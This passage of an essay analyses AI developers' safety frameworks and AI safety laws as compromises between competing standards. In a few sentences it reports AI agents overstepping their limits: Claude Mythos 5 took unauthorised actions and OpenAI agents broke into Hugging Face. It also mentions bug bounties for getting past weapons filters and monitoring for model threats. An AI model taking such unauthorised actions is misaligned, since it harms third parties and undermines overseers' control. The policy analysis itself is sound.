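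Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the same question that researchers had answered. The models' median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models were probably repeating what people had written. Kauk warns that the models' answers may suggest a consensus that does not exist among humans.

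## Company safety frameworks as compromises

Scott Aaronson can publish the risk of extinction he would accept because he answers only for himself. A frontier developer that named such a figure would have to defend it to investors, employees, customers and governments at once. Developers instead publish safety frameworks, which are policies that tie safeguards to the dangerous capabilities their models reach. A framework lets a company promise both safety and progress without specifying how much of one it would give up for the other. Boltanski and Thévenot call this kind of arrangement a compromise. Reading the frameworks this way, and sorting their clauses by order of worth, is an interpretation, not a published finding.

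### How people build a compromise

Boltanski and Thévenot's examples, the phrase "workers' rights" and France's Economic and Social Council, suggest how people make a compromise. They name a good that nobody present will oppose and leave open which order of worth decides when parts of that good conflict. Then they build the phrase into documents, thresholds, budgets and offices that are hard to remove, so a critic has to dismantle these as well as win the argument.

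The dispute over Uber in Montréal, whose outcome is known, illustrates these steps. In 2014 the company began offering rides in private cars whose drivers had no taxi permits. Taxi owners, some of whom had borrowed heavily to buy a permit, called this unfair competition, and the mayor called it illegal. They wanted the same rules for everyone who sells rides, which is a civic demand. Uber's defenders pointed to low prices, a market claim, and short waits, an industrial one.

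In 2016 Uber and the government of Quebec agreed to a one-year pilot project. Few people could object to better passenger transport, and by calling the project a pilot, both sides could put off deciding whether to keep the permit system. The agreement also had concrete terms, including a fee on each ride and driver training. When the pilot came up for renewal in 2017, the government raised the required training from 20 to 35 hours. Uber threatened to leave the province, then stayed. Two years later Quebec abolished the permits and compensated their owners.

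Once the pilot existed, the two sides argued less about whether Uber should be there at all and more about hours and fees, which they could adjust. This helped Uber, because a compromise that postpones ranking the competing standards favours whoever can carry on in the meantime, and Uber's cars were on the road throughout. An AI company that keeps training models while it refines its own safety policy has the same advantage.

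### Anthropic's bargain of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. Like "workers' rights", the name combines terms from two different standards. "Scaling" means training ever larger models, which a company does to have better products to sell, while "responsible" implies duties to people who may never buy them. The name is hard to object to, because hardly anybody favours irresponsible scaling.

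Announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described the original rules as "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, the company would bring in stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher numbers for more capable models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the clause that later caused the most trouble, a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

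Compromises usually avoid ranking the goods they combine, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy put safety ahead of progress by committing the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind. However, Anthropic had defined only AI Safety Levels 2 and 3 in detail and had deliberately left level 4 and above largely blank. The company had therefore promised to stop at a threshold it had not yet defined, so people who disagreed about where to set it could all welcome the policy.

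Anthropic hoped its policy would influence both its own decisions and those of others. Within the company, the policy would serve an industrial purpose by making safeguards a condition of launching a model. It would also serve a civic purpose, because when a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would take the evidence to governments and ask them to act. Finally, it would use the market to encourage what Anthropic calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards.

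In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), explains how this competition works in hiring. Many recruits, he writes, choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

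In this design, a measured capability triggers a safeguard that protects the public, and competition leads rivals to adopt it. Anthropic gives some evidence that the design worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's announcement, and some companies built filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. The timing fits Anthropic's account, though rivals facing the same public worries might have written such policies anyway.

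Amodei concedes that a race to the top works better if the company running it is in front, and that being in front also speeds up the field. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safeguards. He thinks that the safeguards at the "top" are still woefully inadequate, and that running both races is therefore a bad deal. Judging his objection requires evidence of how much protection the copied safeguards give, not just evidence that rivals copied them.

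Within a year, Anthropic had fallen short of some of its own rules. In October 2024 it admitted, on the page where it logs changes to its policy, that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late (Anthropic 2026). Some evaluations had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and those in one domain had not been designed to show the safety margin the policy specified. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates.

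A three-day delay is trivial, and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily. The remedy matters more, because when the company's practice diverged from a rule, it mostly changed the rule. Anthropic gave a sensible reason for this, that rushed evaluations were worse. But readers could no longer tell from the policy alone which clauses were firm.

### Why version 3.0 dropped the commitment

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The old policy had committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

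One of Anthropic's three reasons was that thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

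Another reason was political. The company had hoped governments would see the danger once models crossed its thresholds, but policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety efforts had made little progress at the US federal level.

Anthropic also argued that no company could build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting a model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft. Meeting RAND's highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

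Of these reasons, only the argument about collective action explains why Anthropic had to drop the pause. With the clause in place, the company might one day have had to stop while its rivals carried on, and then, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Ambiguity had weakened the case Anthropic could make to others, but the old rule still worked inside the company, because Anthropic had put safeguards in place whenever it was unsure. The political climate explains why no government had stepped in to bind the rest of the industry.

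The argument assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it. Jacob Coxon heard the same theory from colleagues when he worked at Anthropic. It may be true, but any developer that thinks itself more careful than its competitors can use it. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would easily comply, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. The two columns are more honest. They also separate two sets of requirements that the 2023 policy had combined. The company's column contains mostly industrial work that Anthropic can do with its own staff, while the industry's column contains demands that could be met only with other companies and probably governments.

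The difference is clearest in the row on automated research. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for threats from people and models, and fund ambitious security projects. The standard in the industry column is much higher. A developer should make a strong argument that even a malicious insider with the most access could not do catastrophic harm, and should have controls that restrain everyone, including the chief executive.

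Anthropic added two documents in place of the pause. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals, which the company calls public goals and not hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must describe the threats, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Unlike economists who weigh extinction against growth, Anthropic does not have to state how much risk it would accept for a given benefit, so it can conclude that the benefits justify the risk without telling readers how much larger the risk would have to be to change that conclusion.

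### The charge of a broken promise

Critics accuse Anthropic of going back on a safety commitment, and the company's own records support the charge. Its policy changelog still includes the summary of the October 2024 revision, in which Anthropic said it was maintaining "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. It withdrew that commitment sixteen months later.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. Two weeks later it rewrote its safety policy. A critic can say that the company gave up its promise just as keeping it was about to become burdensome. Anthropic's account fits the dates equally well, since it had said that it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels.

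Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but wrote in his own name, answered the charge on the day of the release. In his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He grants that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did to stop himself steering towards the Sirens.

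Karnofsky's answer works well against the claim that Anthropic broke its own rules. It is weaker against the complaint about trust, which belongs to domestic worth, because people who relied on the company relied on the impression it gave and not on the exact terms. By Amodei's account, the race to the top depends on such people. Recruits who joined because of a responsible practice gave up other offers to do so, and rivals copied the practice because they thought it was winning recruits. A company that can drop the practice after attracting these recruits gains a hiring advantage without bearing the full burden of the practice.

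Critics and defenders also disagree about what a promise is for. Defenders of the change ask which policy leads to the least danger now, given what rivals are doing. Critics say the commitment was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when it became inconvenient for the company, and that a commitment that lapses under competitive pressure gives no protection against it. The defenders' question is the better guide to what Anthropic should have done in February 2026, but acting on it gives outsiders a reason to discount the company's future commitments.

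Since then, the company has become more answerable to the market. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest share sale on record. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a statement accusing the company of taking severe risks appeared the day before. Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led the statement, which more than 1,000 people have signed.

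### What happens when a rival does less

Anthropic's competitors had already dealt with the problem that led it to rewrite its policy. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. At "Critical", OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met the standard. The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" and attaches security and deployment measures to them.

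Each framework includes a way out if other developers are less careful. The table sets the clauses side by side.

| Framework | What the company may do when a rival does less | What it has to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Continue, unless it has a clear lead or all relevant rivals have strong safeguards | If risk across the industry is high and its case rests partly on rivals' risks, publish a comparison with them; if that argument plays a major role, also get approval from its board and trustees |
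| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Make its adoption of the measures depend on whether others adopt similar ones | The clause names no steps |

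OpenAI's clause gives outsiders the most to check, because the company has to announce that it is lowering its requirements and say why. But OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk will rise. Google DeepMind argues that some measures protect society only if every relevant developer takes them. This is true of guarding weights, since a thief who cannot steal one company's model can steal another's. It is less true of making one's own models safe, because a misaligned model at one company can do harm no matter how careful the others are.

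Clauses like these allow the least careful developer to weaken other companies' policies. If one company releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, a second may relax its own rules until they are only slightly stricter, and a third may cite both. Every policy becomes weaker, though no company has violated its own. Anthropic gave this danger as its reason for dropping the pause.

Anthropic's appendix on competitors also contains clauses that can tighten the company's obligations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as needed until it can make that argument or loses its lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match or exceed their safeguards, again delaying if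 necessary. If one competitor has a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay.

The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay if several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the situation people fear most. Anthropic writes only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. This situation is also the most likely one, since Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

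The clause about careful rivals is also hard to trigger because Anthropic would need strong evidence about the safeguards of companies that have good reason to keep their methods secret. If rivals redact as heavily as Anthropic did in METR's study of it, they can't show one another that they are being careful, and a promise to match careful rivals will seldom apply.

### Clauses with objects and staff behind them

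Anthropic's policy has been through nine versions in under three years, so looking at which clauses were kept, changed or dropped can show whether Boltanski and Thévenot were right that things and institutions make a compromise last.

| Clause | What stood behind it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards | Filters, access controls, security measures | In use since May 2025 and kept in version 3.4 |
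| Responsible Scaling Officer | A permanent post | Kept in every version |
| Goal of finding ways round its own filters better than outside testers do | An automated system, a rival to beat and a deadline | Met on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early |
| Evaluations every three months | A timetable | Stretched to six months in 2024 |
| Safeguards for ASL-4 and above | Nothing, as Anthropic had left them undefined | Replaced by a recommendation to make a "strong argument" |
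| Pause if safeguards lag | A promise | Dropped in February 2026 |

The pattern roughly matches the theory's prediction. The goal about filters shows how much an object can help. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company compared its automated system with the "bug bounties" it had run between April and September, in which it pays outsiders to get past its filters on biological weapons. The comparison gave staff a number of discoveries to beat, so they could tell whether they had succeeded. Nobody could have used such a number to judge whether Anthropic had made a "strong argument".

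Anthropic weakened some commitments even though they were tied to objects such as security standards and reports. On 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its security standard had to stop. It reasoned that few employees were capable of stealing a model and that they hardly changed the risk. The July 2026 revision of its framework required it to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff. Both clauses remained but applied more narrowly, a change that is easier to miss than a deletion.

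Formal offices gained power in one respect. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and it must approve the reviewers. Neither the reviewers nor their superiors may hold a financial interest in Anthropic, or have a family member, partner or housemate who works there. These rules guard against the kind of conflict of interest in Boltanski and Thévenot's example of the mayor whose cousin won the building contract.

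However, cost explains the table about as well as objects do. Anthropic said that it had implemented ASL-3 at reasonable cost. A company will readily hire an officer or build a filter if doing so barely slows it down, whereas a pause could make it lose its position in the market. Perhaps the cheap clauses lasted, and acquired staff and equipment, because they were cheap. An expensive clause backed by staff and equipment could distinguish between the two explanations, but the policy has never contained one.

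The threshold for automated research is a harder case because Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten it, even though many people work on measuring it. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant doubling the pace of AI progress as a whole, not the productivity of researchers. Version 3.4 excluded cases in which other factors cancel out the speedup from AI. Each change resolved a real ambiguity, but together they have left outsiders following a threshold that changes as the company approaches it.

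Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which had read the private version, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports METR's calculation that the private report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

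On 10 November Anthropic declared, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale, that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits, which may be why Anthropic made its plainest statement there, after leaving the matter for later in its voluntary policy.

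The declaration also exposed a gap in the policy. The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic based its finding on a trend and on future models, and the day before, it had said that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to cross the threshold. The company can therefore have met the threshold even if none of its released models counts as highly capable. METR's review went ahead anyway, so the gap has done no harm so far.

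### Pauses that no clause required

Anthropic has paused training more often since it dropped its promise to do so. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company halted training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it had reported in late July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. OpenAI had already paused for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. These pauses are evidence against the idea that a company without a binding commitment to pause will never do so. But they followed public embarrassments, when continuing would also have hurt the companies.

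In November the company went further without an incident to prompt it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports from Amodei's essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. It had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment, and would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's claim that six weeks is "very substantial" in so close a race.

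His critics applied a different standard to the same delay, asking how long it would postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, modelled this effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because research continues while pretraining is delayed. The 14-day rule would have a larger effect if Anthropic followed it throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

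Both claims can be true. Six weeks is a large sacrifice in market worth, which depends on a company's lead, but a small one in the industrial terms that matter for safety, which depend on how much time people gain to prepare. Amodei's figure shows what Anthropic gives up by delaying, and Lifland's estimates what everyone else gains, although it comes from a model with wide uncertainty. Olle Häggström, who had compared AI development to driving in fog near the Grand Canyon, found even the waiting period absurdly short. He had likened Amodei's proposal to slowing down from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, but in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he changed the lower speed to 85.

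Amodei still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He describes the waiting period as an experiment and says he hopes to formalise the voluntary steps over time. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy does not require these steps or set how long they last, so the company could end any of them at any time without breaking the policy.

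## Laws and government testing schemes as compromises

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because it had written the promise itself. A company can't amend a statute on its own, so the bargaining happens before the text is final, and much of it is about definitions. Legislators who disagree about whether the main danger of AI is extinction or fraud can still vote for the same bill if they accept its definition of the companies it covers. Sorting the clauses of these laws by order of worth is an interpretation, not a published finding.

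### The bill that Newsom vetoed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill by San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it covered AI models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused critical harm.

JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reports that the Assembly approved the bill by 49 votes to 15. Elon Musk supported it, while Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, said it could hurt innovation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

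In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) asked whether a threshold should depend on a model's cost and computing power or on the system's actual risks. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Courthouse News also quotes him as worrying that the bill might curtail innovation.

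Newsom's reasons for rejecting the bill conflict with each other. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a better law would cover more models, but a governor worried about innovation would want it to cover fewer. Newsom was probably right that computing power is a crude measure of danger, but that was a reason to repair the test rather than reject the bill.

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to regulating how people use AI instead of how companies develop it. He argued that if a company has built a system unsafely, the state cannot enforce limits on its users, let alone on the system itself.

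### The same number in a new bargain

Newsom then convened a group of AI experts, who reported in June 2025. They found fixed thresholds both too narrow and too broad, according to *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. They preferred to judge a model by what it can do, who can use it and where, and how it behaves when testers try to make it misbehave. Under this approach, a small model that helps people write malware would get more scrutiny than a large one that only analyses a company's accounts.

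Wiener drew on their advice in July when he expanded another of his bills, SB 53. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes the approach as "trust, but verify". But the bill kept its fixed threshold of 10^26 operations.

The sponsors made other concessions, according to two analyses by California Assembly committee staff. In July, to spare start-ups, a committee limited the definition of a large developer to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue. By September, according to the later analysis, legislators had responded to opponents by raising this threshold to $500 million, dropping independent audits planned from 2030 and removing the attorney general's power to make adjustments by regulation.

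The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September. He accepted the threshold he had objected to a year earlier, but companies that crossed it now mainly had to publish and report information. Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law* describes this compromise as starting with transparency to build the evidence for later rules. Winshell (2025), *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, describes it as a law that the technology industry's lobbying weakened.

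### SB 53 clause by clause

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the statute, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains whom it covers. The table lists the law's main clauses.

| Clause | Content | Order of worth |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later modifications | Industrial |
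| Large frontier developer | Annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates | Market |
| Catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Civic, partly in market units |
| Published framework | Large developers must explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and do what they have published | Industrial content, civic publicity |
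| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Civic |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against certain safety staff | Civic, against a domestic claim to loyalty |
| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation by a large developer | Civic |

The revenue clause uses a market measure for reasons of fairness, not to reward commercial success. Legislators took revenue as a sign of who could afford the paperwork. The table therefore codes each clause by the evidence it relies on, and legislators may have had another kind of reason for including it.

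The clause on catastrophic risk sets a threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million a person, twice the value that US agencies usually put on a life. But legislators did not have to agree on this rate, because meeting either threshold is enough. The clause is a coupling, like those that Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio found in Finland.

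This law covers a large accident only if the model gave expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. It does not help people refused loans by a biased system, however many there are.

The whistleblower clause covers fewer people than its name suggests. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this to late amendments. The clause protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, when they report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. METR is none of these, so the clause would not have protected what Tomek Korbak told METR, even if his job at OpenAI qualified him.

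California trusts the companies to design their own precautions and lets officials check their claims. The law also relies on outsiders to read the companies' frameworks and object. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so the company has more to fear from publicity. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach as a way to avoid writing rules too early, which may entrench bad policy, or too late, which may leave people unprotected.

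### How New York and the European Union settled

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power and forbade them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments dropped the ban on release, brought the definitions close to California's, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

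The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act kept some of what they wanted. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them when the law takes effect in January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the act, unlike most comparable schemes, has no whistleblower protection. California's existing law made the compromise easier, since companies that already had to comply with it could hardly argue that the same definitions were unworkable in New York. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since passed a similar law.

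In Europe, by contrast, the law came first and bargaining over the details followed. The EU's AI Act of 2024 obliges companies to assess and reduce "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models, but leaves open how. The European Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice, and they revised several drafts after comments from about a thousand companies, academics and campaigners. They published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires a written framework, evaluations, protection of model weights and reports of serious incidents.

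Companies must obey the Act but can choose whether to sign the code. A company that signs and follows the code has an accepted way of showing that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses must convince the Commission by other means. This arrangement gives companies certainty, which has market value, and gives officials a set of industrial tests that they could not have written alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

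The chapter requires more outside scrutiny than SB 53. Companies generally have to bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The experts reached agreement partly by narrowing the range of risks covered. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The final list omits it and contains chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Timnit Gebru and others who want lawmakers to start from present harms could fairly say that the compromise left out their concerns.

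### When most new models fall below the line

Computing power has practical advantages as a threshold. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the criteria officials must use when they review SB 53's definitions each year. Developers should, if possible, know before training whether the law will cover them, the calculation should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it. A count of operations meets the first two criteria well.

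On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. These included some that had advanced the frontier, and many had used considerably fewer. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) adds that, according to Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power behind Claude. Nobody outside the company could verify the count, so it does badly on the last criterion.

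Anthropic probably remains subject to California's SB 53. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, so one model above the computing-power threshold is enough. In a thread under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, one commenter points out that Anthropic's largest models may well exceed it. But the duties to publish a report on each new frontier model and to report incidents apply only to models above the threshold. Anthropic could therefore have to report on a weaker model that used a lot of computing power but not on a stronger model that used less.

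The break-in at Hugging Face had already exposed a gap in SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state found the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. Lowering that threshold would not by itself have made a report compulsory, because most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the break-in hurt nobody. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047, though it used the same computing threshold.

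Since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25, the level at which the EU presumes a model carries systemic risk. McCandlish said this threshold might affect Anthropic more than other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. If so, the proposal does not fit well with David Sacks's charge that Anthropic seeks rules to burden its rivals. The revenue clause would still spare small companies the heaviest duties.

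A lower line also wears out. Suppose training becomes more efficient by a factor $e$ each year. A model that needed 10^26 operations at the start can be matched after $t$ years with

$$\frac{10^{26}}{e^{t}}$$

operations, which falls to 10^25 when $e^t = 10$. With a threefold improvement each year this takes about 2.1 years, and with a sixfold improvement about 1.3. These rates are only illustrations, but at either of them legislators would have to reopen the bargain every year or two.

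SB 53 is hard to adjust when its computing threshold misleads, because officials can recommend a new definition but the legislature has to pass it. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*, the text of SB 1047, would have let a state agency reset the threshold by regulation. Under the EU's Act, the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, and a company above it can argue that its model is safe, so European officials can act on evidence other than the amount of computing.

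Replacing computing power as the measure is harder than lowering the threshold. In November Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed voluntary common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that loss doesn't measure what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good answers. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

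Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such limits as one measure among several but warn that developers could cheat. Their example is a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would presumably score badly on ordinary text. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers people fear, but a developer learns the results only after training, so they fail the criterion that computing power meets best.

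California has meanwhile revisited its own compromise. In September 2026 Newsom signed laws on independent verifiers and AI auditors. He then issued an order on safety that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he noted that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in the state and called growth "fully compatible" with guardrails.

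The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, go much further than SB 53. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's announcement, proposes baseline state standards for all AI companies, compulsory independent testing, and powers to order emergency shutdowns and cap AI systems' development of their own successors. Nick Maduros, the official in charge, called safety and innovation "two sides of the same coin". Like "workers' rights", the phrase combines two standards without ranking them, but a regulator who orders a shutdown will have to rank them. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature will decide whether any of this becomes law.

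### Voluntary testing and an export ban

Federal officials reached a more ambiguous compromise on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. Developers could then ask whether an unreleased model qualified as a "covered frontier model" and give the government early access to it.

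People in the administration had bargained over the length of that access. In *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a forum post, one critic compares the order with an earlier draft that Trump had declined to sign. The main change was that the review before release could last 30 days instead of 90. The critic considered this a win for officials concerned with safety and a loss for Sacks's side, and thought it wrong to keep the details secret from the public and the companies' staff.

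The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* nonetheless argues that it lays the groundwork for a compulsory scheme, because such a scheme would need a benchmark that detects dangerous models. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have required licences without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

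Ten days later the Commerce Department controlled a release in another way, using export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted.

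Export-control law is a poor fit for this purpose. An essay in the Harvard Law Review explains that the Commerce Department itself does not consider potential access to outputs that do not yet exist a "release". The department could in principle have listed the models as controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. But Anthropic's models were back after nineteen days, and few lawsuits end that quickly, so a company in a close race may comply with an order that it would eventually defeat in court.

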